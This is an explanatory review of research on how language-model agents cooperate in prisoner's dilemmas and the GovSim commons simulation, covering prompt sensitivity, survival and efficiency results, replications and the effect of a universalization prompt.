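# How framing, prompts and model choice change cooperation among language-model agents

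## What the games measure and what a cooperative disposition would be

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude, reads a description of a situation and chooses what to do next. Companies increasingly let such agents negotiate and decide on people's behalf, so researchers want to know whether the agents cooperate. They mostly test this by having the agents play social dilemmas, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does so. The results depend heavily on the set-up. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of GPT-5.2 agents a description of their character, either as a short paragraph or as a bullet list in nearly the same words. The agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list. The same edit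 changed DeepSeek-V3.2's cooperation rate by about one point.

Researchers usually measure the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which an agent makes the cooperative move. The conclusions it supports depend on the rules of the games and on how a model comes to play them.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised this game in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect, defection being the selfish move. Ye and colleagues use the standard payoffs:

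| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 each | 0 for the player, 5 for the other |
| **Player defects** | 5 for the player, 0 for the other | 1 each |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns more in both cases, so game theorists call it the dominant strategy. The other player faces the same payoffs, so two players who care only about their own points both defect and earn 1 each, although they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by switching alone.

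Repetition can change this, as long as nobody knows which round is the last. Let δ be the probability that another round follows, and suppose the partner plays "grim trigger": cooperate until the other side defects once, then defect for good. A player who always cooperates can expect 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which sums to 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects at once collects 5 and then 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well when

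3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which reduces to δ ≥ 1/2.

Sustaining cooperation with a more forgiving partner requires a higher chance of future rounds. "Tit-for-tat" cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move, so a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating against it earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Steady cooperation earns at least as much only when δ is at least 2/3. Even then, cooperation is not guaranteed, because two players who always defect are also in equilibrium. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of language models in social dilemmas, states the theory's prediction that a lower chance of future rounds should discourage cooperation.

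The argument fails when players know which round is last. In a ten-round game, a selfish player defects in round ten because no rounds follow it. Cooperating in round nine then cannot secure cooperation in round ten, so the player defects in both, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Many experiments with language models still announce the length of the game, which was ten rounds for Ye and colleagues. People follow this backward reasoning only loosely. When Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, the two often cooperated. A high cooperation rate in a ten-round game therefore departs from the textbook solution for selfish players, and the payoffs alone do not explain it.

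### Public goods and common pools

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put in a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor r and divides it equally among all players, including those who put in nothing.

In a public goods game, four players might start with 10 coins each, and the pot might be multiplied by a factor r of 2 and split equally. If all four contribute everything, the pot of 40 becomes 80 and each player leaves with 20. If one player keeps her coins, the pot of 30 becomes 60 and pays 15 to everyone, so she has 25 and the three contributors have 15. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. With N players, each coin contributed returns r/N coins to the player who gave it, which here is half a coin. As long as r is between 1 and N, contributing lowers a player's own payoff but raises the group's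 total.

A common-pool resource is a stock, such as a fishery or a pasture, that everyone in a group can take from, and whatever one person takes is no longer available to the others. The stock regrows between periods, so it lasts if the group takes no more than regrows. Agents in GovSim, a 2024 simulation, face the problem of keeping such a stock from running out.

### How a language model plays

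A language model keeps no memory from one call to the next, so the code around it has to rebuild the whole situation as text before every move. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness.

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a longer study of the same game, shows what this involves. Each prompt opens with a persona instruction, a passage telling the agent what character to have. Here it tells the agent to maximise its long-term payoff and look for exploitable patterns in the opponent's play. The prompt then gives the number of rounds, the two permitted moves, the four payoffs and the history of the game so far. It ends by asking for an action ("Cooperate" or "Defect") and a short reason, in a fixed format. The harness sends this to both agents, and neither sees the other's current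 choice. It then extracts the two actions, works out the points, adds the round to the history and writes the next prompt.

When a model's reply does not fit the required format, Ye and colleagues retry once and then record a defection. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, retry up to twice before recording a defection, and they check that these default defections make up no more than 2 per cent of decisions. They point out that this rule can only lower the measured cooperation rate. Without such a check, a model that formats its replies badly would look more selfish than it is.

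Both groups use a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but they also differ in how they present it. Han and colleagues tell a story about a criminal interrogation, state the payoffs as penalties to keep low, and call the moves "Option A" and "Option B" so that neither name makes a move sound better. Ye and colleagues label the cooperative move "Cooperate".

Models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different moves. Researchers therefore repeat each complete game, called a run, and average the results. Ye and colleagues use 30 runs per condition. With two agents and ten rounds, that makes 600 decisions, but they correctly treat the run as the unit of analysis because moves within a game depend on one another. A single defection in round two may provoke eight more. Other averages use fewer runs, such as the six to ten played by each of the three models in *Understanding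 LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025).

The model's partner may be a program that follows a fixed rule, such as tit-for-tat, or a second copy of the same model. Han and colleagues use only copies, while Ye and colleagues use both. When a model plays its copy, each agent's cooperation rate partly reflects how the other behaved.

### Dispositions and surface cues

A cooperative disposition is a tendency to cooperate that stays the same across descriptions of the same situation and varies only with features that bear on the choice. The definition concerns what an agent would do across a range of circumstances, just as sugar is soluble even when it is dry, so it doesn't require feelings or good intentions. An agent can also have a cooperative disposition and a low cooperation rate. In a ten-round game against a constant defector, a tit-for-tat player cooperates only in the first round,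 but its disposition is as steady as that of a player who cooperates every time.

A surface cue is a feature of the prompt that changes an agent's behaviour without changing the choice it faces. Using bullet points instead of a paragraph is a clear example. The framing of a game, meaning its story, labels and wording, is harder to classify. *Exploit or conform?* (2026) notes that framing appears to affect people largely through their beliefs about what others will do. Someone who hears that she is sharing with friends may expect her partner to cooperate. If she is willing to cooperate with cooperators, that expectation is relevant to her choice, and changing her behaviour is not inconsistent.

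Ye and colleagues make a similar distinction. They call a change context-relevant if it has a meaningful counterpart in human behaviour or social theory, and context-irrelevant if it only tests how the researchers built the simulation. They count the framing of the game as relevant and the layout of the persona and of the history as irrelevant. It is an open question whether framing affects language models through their expectations, as it seems to in people. In *Exploit or conform?*, the models' stated beliefs moved towards the majority view in their community under the plainest prompt, while their actions moved away from it. To explain a framing effect by beliefs, an experimenter would have to ask the agent for its forecast and then check that its moves follow from that forecast.

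### Three tests

**Behaviour stays the same under equivalent descriptions.** *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) calls this strategic robustness: the distribution of actions does not change when the prompt changes and the payoffs do not. The simplest case is multiplying every payoff by the same number. If payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are multiplied by ten, defection still dominates in a single round, and the threshold for cooperation against grim trigger is still one half, because (50 − 30)/(50 − 10) equals (5 − 3)/(5 − 1). Han and colleagues base their experiment on this fact, but note that it predicts unchanged behaviour only if the stated payoffs are everything the agent values and the form of the numbers does not affect its choices. People's cooperation also changes with the size of the stakes, usually modestly, so a small shift in a model would be unremarkable, and the size of the effect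 matters more than whether there is one.

**Behaviour changes when incentives or partners change.** Stability alone is weak evidence of a cooperative disposition, since a program that prints "Cooperate" every time is perfectly stable. An agent that responds to its situation should cooperate more when cooperation costs less or another round is more likely, and less with a partner who keeps defecting. The public goods game can test the response to cost. In a group of four, each coin contributed costs the giver 0.725 coins if contributions are multiplied by 1.1, 0.5 if the factor is 2, and 0.275 if it is 2.9. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* used those three factors with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large and ChatGPT 4.0, and found that cooperation rose with the factor in all three models. This is the expected direction, but the models may have been responding to the larger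 number in the prompt rather than the lower cost. Repeating the experiment with all the payoffs rescaled would help to separate the two explanations, because rescaling changes the numbers but not the incentives.

Another check is whether cooperation changes when partners do. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1 per cent of decisions when they kept the same partner and in 28.5 per cent when the experimenters shuffled the partners. Most of the models did not show this drop, and one, Qwen, cooperated every time in both conditions. Qwen could be a principled cooperator that refuses to exploit strangers, and the partner experiment cannot rule that out. But a principled cooperator should also keep cooperating when the experimenter reformats the prompt, so this explanation also needs to be tested with equivalent descriptions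 of the game.

**Behaviour carries over to new games.** An agent that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma because of a general tendency should also contribute to a common pot and limit its catch in a shared fishery. Its cooperation rates need not match across games, since the temptations differ, but a pattern such as returning cooperation for cooperation should reappear. Testing only the prisoner's dilemma is not enough, because so much has been written about it that a model's training data may have included the game and its standard commentary many times.

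This problem has already appeared in psychological tests of language models. Models passed classic tests of whether they can track what another person believes, but their performance fell sharply when critics changed the test stories slightly, for example by giving the cupboards transparent doors. van Duijn and colleagues treat this as a problem of construct validity, because good results on a test designed for humans do not establish that a model has the underlying capacity in a robust and general form. They also describe a gap between what models can state and what they do. In a coordination game where two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers, GPT-4 could say that taking turns was the solution but did not take turns when it played. Asking a model whether it is cooperative therefore cannot replace observing how it plays.

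### What one cooperation rate leaves open

Cooperation rates differ widely between models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports a range from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent, against an average of 37 per cent for people in single-round prisoner's dilemmas, and suggests that training gives models "implicit cooperative dispositions". Differences that large need explaining, but a cooperation rate alone is not enough to establish a disposition. A rate measured with one prompt doesn't show whether the behaviour would persist if the game were described differently, respond to changes in incentives or partner, or carry over to other games. Han and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier studies. They argue that a rate from a single payoff table may reflect a stable property of the model, an artefact of the scale and framing, or a quite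 different rule of play.

The last possibility arises even within one game. In game theory, a strategy is a rule for choosing each move based on the history so far, and very different strategies can produce the same cooperation rate. In a ten-round game, an agent that cooperates for five rounds and then defects for five has a rate of 50 per cent. So do two tit-for-tat players if one defects by mistake in the first round, because each then copies the other's last move and they alternate to the end. An agent that tosses a coin also averages 50 per cent. Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation both have a rate of 100 per cent with a partner who always cooperates, but with one who always defects, tit-for-tat's rate is 10 per cent while unconditional cooperation's is still 100.

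Han and colleagues try to infer the rule an agent is following by comparing each ten-round record with four standard strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats a move that scored well and otherwise switches. They report only which strategy the play most resembles, because several often fit the same record. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* recommends a simpler addition, measuring how often an agent cooperates after its opponent has cooperated and how often after its opponent has defected. These two rates would distinguish tit-for-tat from unconditional cooperation in any game where the opponent defects at least once before the final round.

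## The GovSim commons experiments of 2024

GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation, gives five language-model agents a shared resource and records how long it lasts. Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced it in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), presented at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and tested sixteen models, including GPT-4o and Claude-3 Opus. Most groups ruined their resource within a simulated month or two. Newer models have replaced those tested, but the set-up still matters because researchers continue to build on the simulation.

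### One month at the lake

In the main scenario, the fishery, five fishermen called John, Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. All five run on the same model and receive the same rules. Each ton of fish earns $1,000, and each fisherman's goal is to "optimize his income in the long run over many months". The rules include an example in which the five catch a total of 30 of the lake's 90 tons, and the lake is full again a month later. Piatti and colleagues worded the instructions to avoid priming the agents towards cooperation or greed, although this example shows a restrained catch.

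Each month has the same steps:

1. Each agent privately chooses a catch. Its prompt contains the rules, its memories of earlier months and the current stock, and asks it to think step by step.
2. The software carries out all five choices at once. If the agents want more fish than the lake holds, the software hands out one ton at a time to a randomly chosen agent that still wants more, until the lake is empty. *Kant-Q* (2026), a later study that rebuilt the fishery, uses the same rule.
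3. A moderator, the Mayor, announces what everyone caught, and the agents discuss it in a group chat. Each then writes down what it wants to remember.
4. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the lake collapses and nobody can fish again.

A run lasts at most twelve months. The rules do not include this limit, so the agents cannot reason backwards from a final month, as players can in a game announced to last ten rounds. Because of the order of the steps, the agents make their first catch before any of them has spoken.

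The other two scenarios use the same arithmetic in different settings. In the pasture, shepherds decide how many flocks to graze on 100 hectares of grass, and each flock eats one hectare. In the pollution scenario, factory owners decide how many pallets of widgets to make, and each pallet pollutes 1 per cent of a river. The remaining grass or clean water doubles every month, as the fish do.

### How much the lake can bear

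The sustainability threshold is the most the group can take in a month without leaving a smaller stock for the next. Piatti and colleagues define it as

f(t) = max{x : g(h(t) − x) ≥ h(t)},

where h(t) is the stock at the start of month t, x is the group's total catch and g is the growth factor. Because the stock doubles, g is 2, and the condition 2(h − x) ≥ h reduces to x ≤ h/2. The group can safely take half of whatever is there. With a full lake that is 50 tons, or 10 for each agent.

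Three constant catches show how little room there is for error:

| Catch wanted by each agent | Stock at start of months 1, 2 and 3 | Result | Average total per agent | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tons | 100, 100, 100 | Lasts all twelve months | 120 tons | 100% |
| 12 tons | 100, 80, 40 | Collapses in month three | 32 tons | 26.7% |
| 20 tons | 100, then nothing | Collapses in month one | 20 tons | 16.7% |

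Agents who take 12 tons each remove 60 in the first month, and the remaining 40 double to 80. In the second month they remove another 60, and the remaining 20 double to 40. In the third month they try to take 60 again, which empties the lake. They could have saved it by cutting back, but the safe catch falls with the stock. At 80 tons it is 8 each, so returning to the original 10 would no longer be enough.

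Efficiency is the group's total catch as a share of the maximum sustainable catch, which is 600 tons (50 tons a month for twelve months). The score cannot exceed 100 per cent. A group that empties the lake in the first month catches 100 tons and scores 16.7 per cent, a figure that recurs throughout the results.

Survival time is the number of months a resource lasts, including the month of its collapse, and the survival rate is the share of runs that reach month twelve. Five agents who never fished would have a perfect survival rate, so that measure should be read alongside efficiency, which compares the group's catch with what it could safely have taken. GPT-4o's groups kept the fishery alive in every run but had an efficiency of only 59 per cent. Piatti and colleagues also measure equality, which is 100 when all agents end with the same total, and over-usage, the percentage of individual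 catches that exceed the sustainable level.

The incentives differ from those of a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Suppose four agents take 10 tons each and the fifth asks for all the fish in the lake. Under the allocation rule, the fifth gets about 60 tons, which leaves nothing for later months. If it had taken 10 tons a month, it would have passed 60 tons in month seven and finished with 120. An agent that cares only about its own long-run income should therefore hold back if it trusts the others to do the same. If it expects them to take 20 tons each, it should not hold back, because by taking 10 it would get about 14 tons before the fish ran out, compared with 20 if it had joined in.

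A surviving lake is therefore weak evidence of a cooperative disposition, since patient, self-interested agents would also preserve it. Agents still have an incentive to cheat in small amounts. If one takes 14 tons while the other four make room by taking 9 each, it earns more than they do and the lake survives.

### Results by model

Each model played five runs of each scenario, or fifteen in all. Piatti and colleagues report survival rates as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of surviving runs:

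| Model | Fishery (of 5) | Pasture (of 5) | Pollution (of 5) | Total (of 15) | Survival rate | Mean survival time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 53.3% | 9.3 months |
| Claude-3 Opus | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 46.7% | 6.9 months |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 40.0% | 6.6 months |
| Qwen-110B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 20.0% | 4.5 months |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6.7% | 3.9 months |

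The other eight models in the main comparison never reached month twelve. They were GPT-3.5, Claude-3 Haiku and Sonnet, two sizes of Llama-3, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen-72B. Three older Llama-2 models, which Piatti and colleagues report separately, also failed every time. Most of these groups destroyed the resource in the first month.

Among the top three models, each survived in only one more run than the next. If the fifteen runs were independent draws, GPT-4o's eight survivals would be compatible with a true survival rate of about 30 to 75 per cent, and GPT-4-turbo's six with a rate of about 20 to 64 per cent. Even a model with no survivals could have a true rate of up to about 20 per cent. The published intervals for survival time are similarly wide, at 9.3 ± 2.2 months for GPT-4o and 6.9 ± 2.9 months for Claude-3 Opus.

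The true uncertainty is probably larger still, because Piatti and colleagues set the models' temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable next word each time and removes most of the randomness. Five runs of one scenario start from the same text and may unfold in much the same way, so they carry less information than five independent trials. The results support a broad divide between a few of the largest models, which sometimes sustained a resource, and the rest, which did not, but they are not enough to rank GPT-4o, Claude-3 Opus and GPT-4-turbo.

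Newer models did better in a related test. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran eight later models in an altered fishery where an agent drops out if it cannot cover its living costs. When the groups had no power to make laws, at least one agent remained after all twelve rounds in 72.5 per cent of runs.

### The same mathematics, different stories

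GPT-4-turbo kept the fishery going for twelve months in all five runs, but the pasture lasted exactly two months in all five. Claude-3 Opus saved the pasture in four runs out of five and lost the river in the first month every time. The stock, growth rate and threshold were the same throughout. GPT-4-turbo's overall survival rate of 40 per cent is the average of 100 per cent in the fishery, 0 per cent in the pasture and 20 per cent in the river, so it does not describe the model's behaviour in any of the three settings.

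Neither model showed a stable disposition to conserve, if that means acting the same way under equivalent descriptions. However, the three stories do not isolate the effect of framing, because their prompts differ in several ways at once. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because an agent has to track only the fish, whereas a shepherd must connect sheep with grass and a factory owner must connect widgets with clean water. That could explain GPT-4-turbo's results, but it fits Claude-3 Opus's poorly, because Opus did slightly better with sheep and grass than with fish.

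The wording may also matter, because the pasture rules switch between "sheep" and "flocks of sheep". A model that confuses the two could misjudge how much grass its animals will eat. Separating the effects of the story, the number of quantities and the inconsistent wording would require prompts that vary one of them at a time.

### A selfish newcomer

Piatti and colleagues tested whether a sustainable arrangement could withstand a selfish member by letting four agents manage the resource for three months and then adding a fifth. They told the newcomer that it knew little of the village's traditions, was willing to break rules and did not care whether any fish were left. All the agents used GPT-4o, the best model in the main comparison.

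The survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent, or from eight of fifteen runs to five. Mean survival time fell from 9.3 to 6.6 months, and efficiency fell from 55.0 to 31.3 per cent. Equality fell from 94.4 to 71.7, as expected when one member takes far more than the others.

All five surviving runs used the fishery scenario. In one fishery run, the newcomer took 40 of the 80 tons the group caught in one month. When the others objected, it agreed to discuss "a more balanced strategy". In another, the newcomer started with a large catch and reduced it over the following months. Conversation could evidently moderate an agent instructed to ignore the future, so a persona instruction does not fix behaviour for the whole run.

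The experiment provides weaker evidence about the damage a selfish agent does. A difference of three runs in fifteen could easily arise by chance. Besides adding the newcomer, the experiment gave the original four agents a new instruction, which said that they had learned to fish from their families and cared about their village and its people. The comparison with the standard game therefore mixes the effect of a selfish agent with that of a persona instruction that should make the others kinder.

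In the pollution scenario, runs with a newcomer lasted 3.4 months on average. The newcomer first harvests in month four, so if Piatti and colleagues counted months as they did elsewhere, at least one group must have ruined the river before the newcomer did anything.

### What discussion contributed

Piatti and colleagues next removed the group chat, but only for the four models that had survived in more than 10 per cent of runs: GPT-4o, Claude-3 Opus, GPT-4-turbo and Qwen-110B. Without discussion, over-usage rose from roughly 24 per cent of catches to 45 per cent, averaged over the models and scenarios. Piatti and colleagues conclude that communication is critical to cooperation.

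Removing discussion had a much weaker effect on survival. Silent groups lasted about one month less on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.109). In the fishery, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo still reached month twelve in every run, and average survival times rose for Qwen-110B and Claude-3 Opus. Discussion seemed to matter more for some combinations of model and scenario. Without it, survival time fell from 10.2 months to 2.3 for Claude-3 Opus in the pasture scenario, and from 9.2 to 2.4 for GPT-4o in the pollution scenario.

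Some of the over-usage figures also conflict with the published definition, which divides the number of excessive catches by the number of all catches. A group of five that lasts one month makes five catches, so its score has to be a multiple of 20 per cent. Claude-3 Haiku's groups lasted one month in every run, yet their reported score is 35.7 per cent in all three scenarios, with no variation. That equals 5 divided by 14, which would result if all five catches were excessive but the software counted fourteen entries.

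One possible explanation is that the software also counted discussion messages. The GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo fishery runs without discussion do fit the published formula. If discussion added entries to the total, it would have lowered the over-usage score without changing any catch, and the real effect of communication could be much smaller than 22 points. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) reran several of the failing models in the fishery with discussion and obtained over-usage of 53 to 100 per cent, compared with 21 to 45 per cent originally.

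Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo sort each message in the agents' conversations into one of eight types. It classed 54 per cent of messages as negotiation, 45 per cent as giving information or proposing solutions, and 1 per cent as concerning excuses or punishment. One of the researchers checked 100 messages and agreed with the model's choice among the eight types 72 per cent of the time.

Most discussions settled on a limit at or below the threshold, and some went well below it. After a month in which the group caught 49 tons, one agent proposed a collective limit of 40 to leave a margin. A lower limit protects the lake against a careless member, but it also means the agents forgo income. Agents that had overfished tended to avoid the subject rather than argue for a larger share.

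### The universalization prompt

Universalization means judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. Philosophers associate it with Immanuel Kant, and psychologists have found that people use it when they judge behaviour in social dilemmas. Piatti and colleagues applied it by adding one sentence to each agent's memory. When the lake is full, the sentence states that the fish population will shrink next month if everyone catches more than 10 tons. The software updates this threshold as the stock changes.

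With this sentence, groups survived four months longer on average, each agent gained 29 more units, and efficiency rose by 24 percentage points. These averages leave out Claude-3 Opus, which was too expensive to rerun, and two combinations of model and scenario that had already reached the maximum survival time.

The average conceals very different responses:

| Model | Fishery: runs surviving (of 5) | Pasture | Pollution |
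|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5, unchanged | 1 to 5 | 2 to 5 |
| Qwen-110B | 2 to 5 | 0 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0 to 5 | 0, unchanged | 0 to 5 |
| Claude-3 Haiku | 0 to 5 | 0 to 3 | 0, unchanged |
| Llama-2-13B | 0, unchanged | 0, unchanged | 0, unchanged |

This one sentence has a large effect on some models. With it, Llama-3-70B went from destroying the lake in the first month to preserving it in every run. In the pasture, the equivalent sentence made no difference, and the model's groups still collapsed immediately.

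Piatti and colleagues attribute the improvement to reasoning about universal rules. But the sentence also gives the answer to the arithmetic problem, so an agent can read the number 10 and catch 10 tons without considering what would happen if everyone did the same. Telling these explanations apart requires at least two more prompts, one that gives only the safe number and one that asks the moral question without it. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, later compared prompts of this kind and found that older models benefited most from explicit limits.

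The extra sentence may also hint at what the researchers want. Under the standard rules, each fisherman's goal is to optimise his income, and he has to work out for himself that this requires restraint. A warning about a shrinking population makes it obvious that the exercise is about conservation, and a model trained to be helpful might conserve fish for that reason, regardless of how well it understands the lake.

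### Foresight, greed and the first catch

Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the collapses to a failure of foresight. They suggest that the agents may be unable to simulate what greedy actions will do to the group over time, though in the abstract they state more firmly that the failures "stem" from this inability. Later researchers used other methods to examine whether it explains failures of cooperation more generally.

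The GovSim researchers' main evidence comes from four reasoning tests, each with 150 questions per scenario. They compared each model's accuracy on these tests with its average survival time in the game. R² is the share of the variation in survival time that a straight-line relationship with the test score accounts for.

| What the model had to do | R² with survival time |
|---|---|
| Predict next month's stock when every agent takes a given amount | 0.69 |
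| Choose its own catch, with no group to consult | 0.92 |
| Work out the largest safe catch, assuming that all agents take the same | 0.76 |
| Work out the largest safe catch, without that assumption in the question | 0.82 |

The strongest correlation, with the second test, is the least informative because that test uses the same question as the game, with different amounts of fish, and so largely measures the game's first move. A model that overfishes when tested alone will also overfish in the first month. Even the best model chose a sustainable catch only about 30 per cent of the time, averaged over the three stories.

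Piatti and colleagues interpret the last test as a measure of whether a model forms beliefs about other agents. The question repeats the third but omits the statement that everybody catches the same amount, and the correct answer is still an equal share of the threshold. A model can therefore pass by assuming equal shares, without predicting what particular partners will do. All four correlations also compare models that differ in overall ability. Stronger models tend to do better at arithmetic, follow long prompts more reliably and negotiate more coherently, so a correlation across models cannot show which skill kept the fish stock from collapsing.

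Results from two models suggest that the collapses were not simply due to an inability to calculate. Llama-3-70B worked out the safe catch correctly in every fishery question that stated the equal-shares assumption, and in 76 per cent of those that did not. But it chose a sustainable catch only 4 per cent of the time, and the fish stock collapsed in the first month of all five runs. Claude-3 Opus was at least 99 per cent accurate on both threshold questions for the polluted river, yet every run there also collapsed in the first month. Both models could find the limit when asked, but did not use it when deciding how much to take. These results are still consistent with a weaker version of the foresight account, in which the models can work out the consequences but do not do so unless asked.

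That version would also explain why the universalization sentence helped Llama-3-70B in the fishery, even though the model could usually have calculated the number it supplied. The sentence may have led the model to apply a limit that it had not been applying.

Greed remains a possible explanation. To collapse the lake in the first month, the five agents have to take more than 95 of its 100 tons, or over 19 each on average. An agent that wants as much income as possible, as soon as possible, would take that much, and so would one that mistakenly thinks a fair catch is one fifth of the lake, or 20 tons. Llama-2-70B's groups emptied the fishery in the first month with a perfect equality score in every run, which means that each agent caught exactly 20 tons. Those catches are consistent with knowing greed, but the agents may instead have divided the stock equally and overlooked the need to leave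 half of it to breed.

A third explanation is that the agents cannot communicate before the first harvest, which Curvo and colleagues consider the main cause of the early collapses. An agent that has not heard from the others may expect them to empty the lake, and so take its share while it can. The lack of early communication cannot be the whole cause, since GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo faced the same restriction and preserved the fishery in every run. It could still have mattered for weaker models, which might have accepted a limit if another agent had proposed one in time.

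The experiment without discussion does not show whether the failing models were greedy, short-sighted or mistaken about the effects of their catch, because Piatti and colleagues ran it only on the four most successful models and removed conversations after the first catch. A better test would let the failing models talk before they fish, and ask each agent how much it expects the others to take and how much will be left. An agent that expects the others to hold back, correctly predicts the collapse and still takes 20 tons would be greedy or short-sighted, while one that expects a full lake next month would have miscalculated.

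## Replications and altered versions of GovSim

When researchers reran GovSim with its original prompts, each model preserved or emptied the lake as it had in the original study. Changing the prompts or the rules often reversed the outcome. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini ruined the fishery in the first month of every run, but its groups lasted all twelve months when the experimenters either added the universalization prompt or replaced the fish with household trash.

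### The original prompts, run again

Curvo and colleagues fixed the set-up files in the original code and ran the fishery three times with each of eight models from the 2024 study. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo again reached month twelve every time. GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and four Llama models again failed, and none lasted beyond the second month. Curvo and colleagues also added four models. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, survived every run and caught 99.5 per cent of the sustainable maximum, while GPT-4o-mini and two small Qwen2.5 models failed every time.

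This agreement shows that the results are repeatable, but the test was a weak one. Curvo and colleagues kept the original prompts and settings and used versions of the OpenAI models dated 2024, so they had little reason to expect different behaviour. Three survivals in three runs are also compatible with a true survival rate as low as 29 per cent.

A group's survival depended largely on its first catch. Groups that took more than 70 per cent of the fish in month one usually collapsed within two months, and groups that took half or less survived. Groups that collapsed at similar speeds could still behave very differently. GPT-4o-mini's five agents each took exactly 20 tons, leaving no fish to breed, so every catch was excessive and the equality score was 100. Groups of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, collapsed almost as fast, but with an equality score of 32. Their over-usage of 16.7 per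 cent fits a single excessive catch in each run, so one agent probably took nearly all the fish.

Some of the reported catches are too large for the reported survival times, so one or the other contains an error. Under the rules, five agents can take an average of at most 20 tons each from a 100-ton lake in one month, yet five of the six models whose groups always collapsed in month one have average totals of 26 to 33 tons per agent. The error probably doesn't affect the division between success and failure, since the surviving groups caught at least 71 tons per agent.

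Later replications overturned one of the original conclusions, that only the largest models can sustain the resource. Silverio (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, tested recent small models and found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B could sustain it. This model has 14 billion parameters, about an eighth as many as Qwen-110B, which sustained the resource in only three of fifteen runs in 2024. It is a distilled reasoning model, a small model trained on the written-out reasoning of a larger one, DeepSeek-R1. Van Erven and colleagues likewise found that models with reasoning-oriented training did better than general-purpose models of similar size, though they needed more computation.

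### The number in the universalization prompt

Nine models had failed in the replication by Curvo and colleagues. With the universalization prompt, four of them lasted all twelve months in every run, three lasted longer than before but still usually or always collapsed, and two did not improve:

| Model | Months survived without the sentence | Months survived with it | Efficiency with it |
|---|---|---|---|
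| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 12.0 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 73.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.0 | 12.0 | 61.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.0 | 12.0 | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 7.7 | 50.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 6.7 | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.3 | 2.3 | 21.6% |
| Llama-2-7B and 13B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 16.7% |

The prompt combines a moral question with a number, but the published wording leaves some doubt about which number the agents see. Piatti and colleagues print the prompt with f(t), the total the group can safely catch. For a full lake that is 50 tons, which would be far too high a limit for one fisherman. In the fishery, however, the number is one agent's equal share, 10 tons.

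GPT-4o-mini's results match the smaller number exactly. In every run, its agents went from taking 20 tons each every month to taking 10.

GPT-4o's response is harder to explain as a moral one. Its groups already preserved the lake without the sentence, but they fished too cautiously and caught only 59.4 per cent of what they safely could. With the sentence, they caught 96.6 per cent, and each agent's total rose from 71 tons to 116. Learning the safe limit gives a cautious fisherman more reason to increase his catch than asking "what if everyone did this?", which gives him little.

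Silverio compared a wider set of prompts, some with explicit numbers and some that appealed only to abstract ethical principles, to separate the effects of the two. The universalization prompt improved results, as Piatti and colleagues had reported, but most of the improvement came from its numerical instruction. Prompts with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones.

Van Erven and colleagues found that newer models did better than older ones when they had to work out the limit themselves instead of being given it in the prompt. The prompts included universalization at several levels of abstraction and a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's test of choosing rules without knowing which position one will occupy.

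The four-month gain is therefore much weaker evidence than it seemed for the original interpretation, that universalization makes models consider the consequences of collective action. Many of the failing models seem to have lacked a usable number when they chose their catch. That fits the earlier finding that Llama-3-70B could calculate the safe catch when asked but did not use it when fishing.

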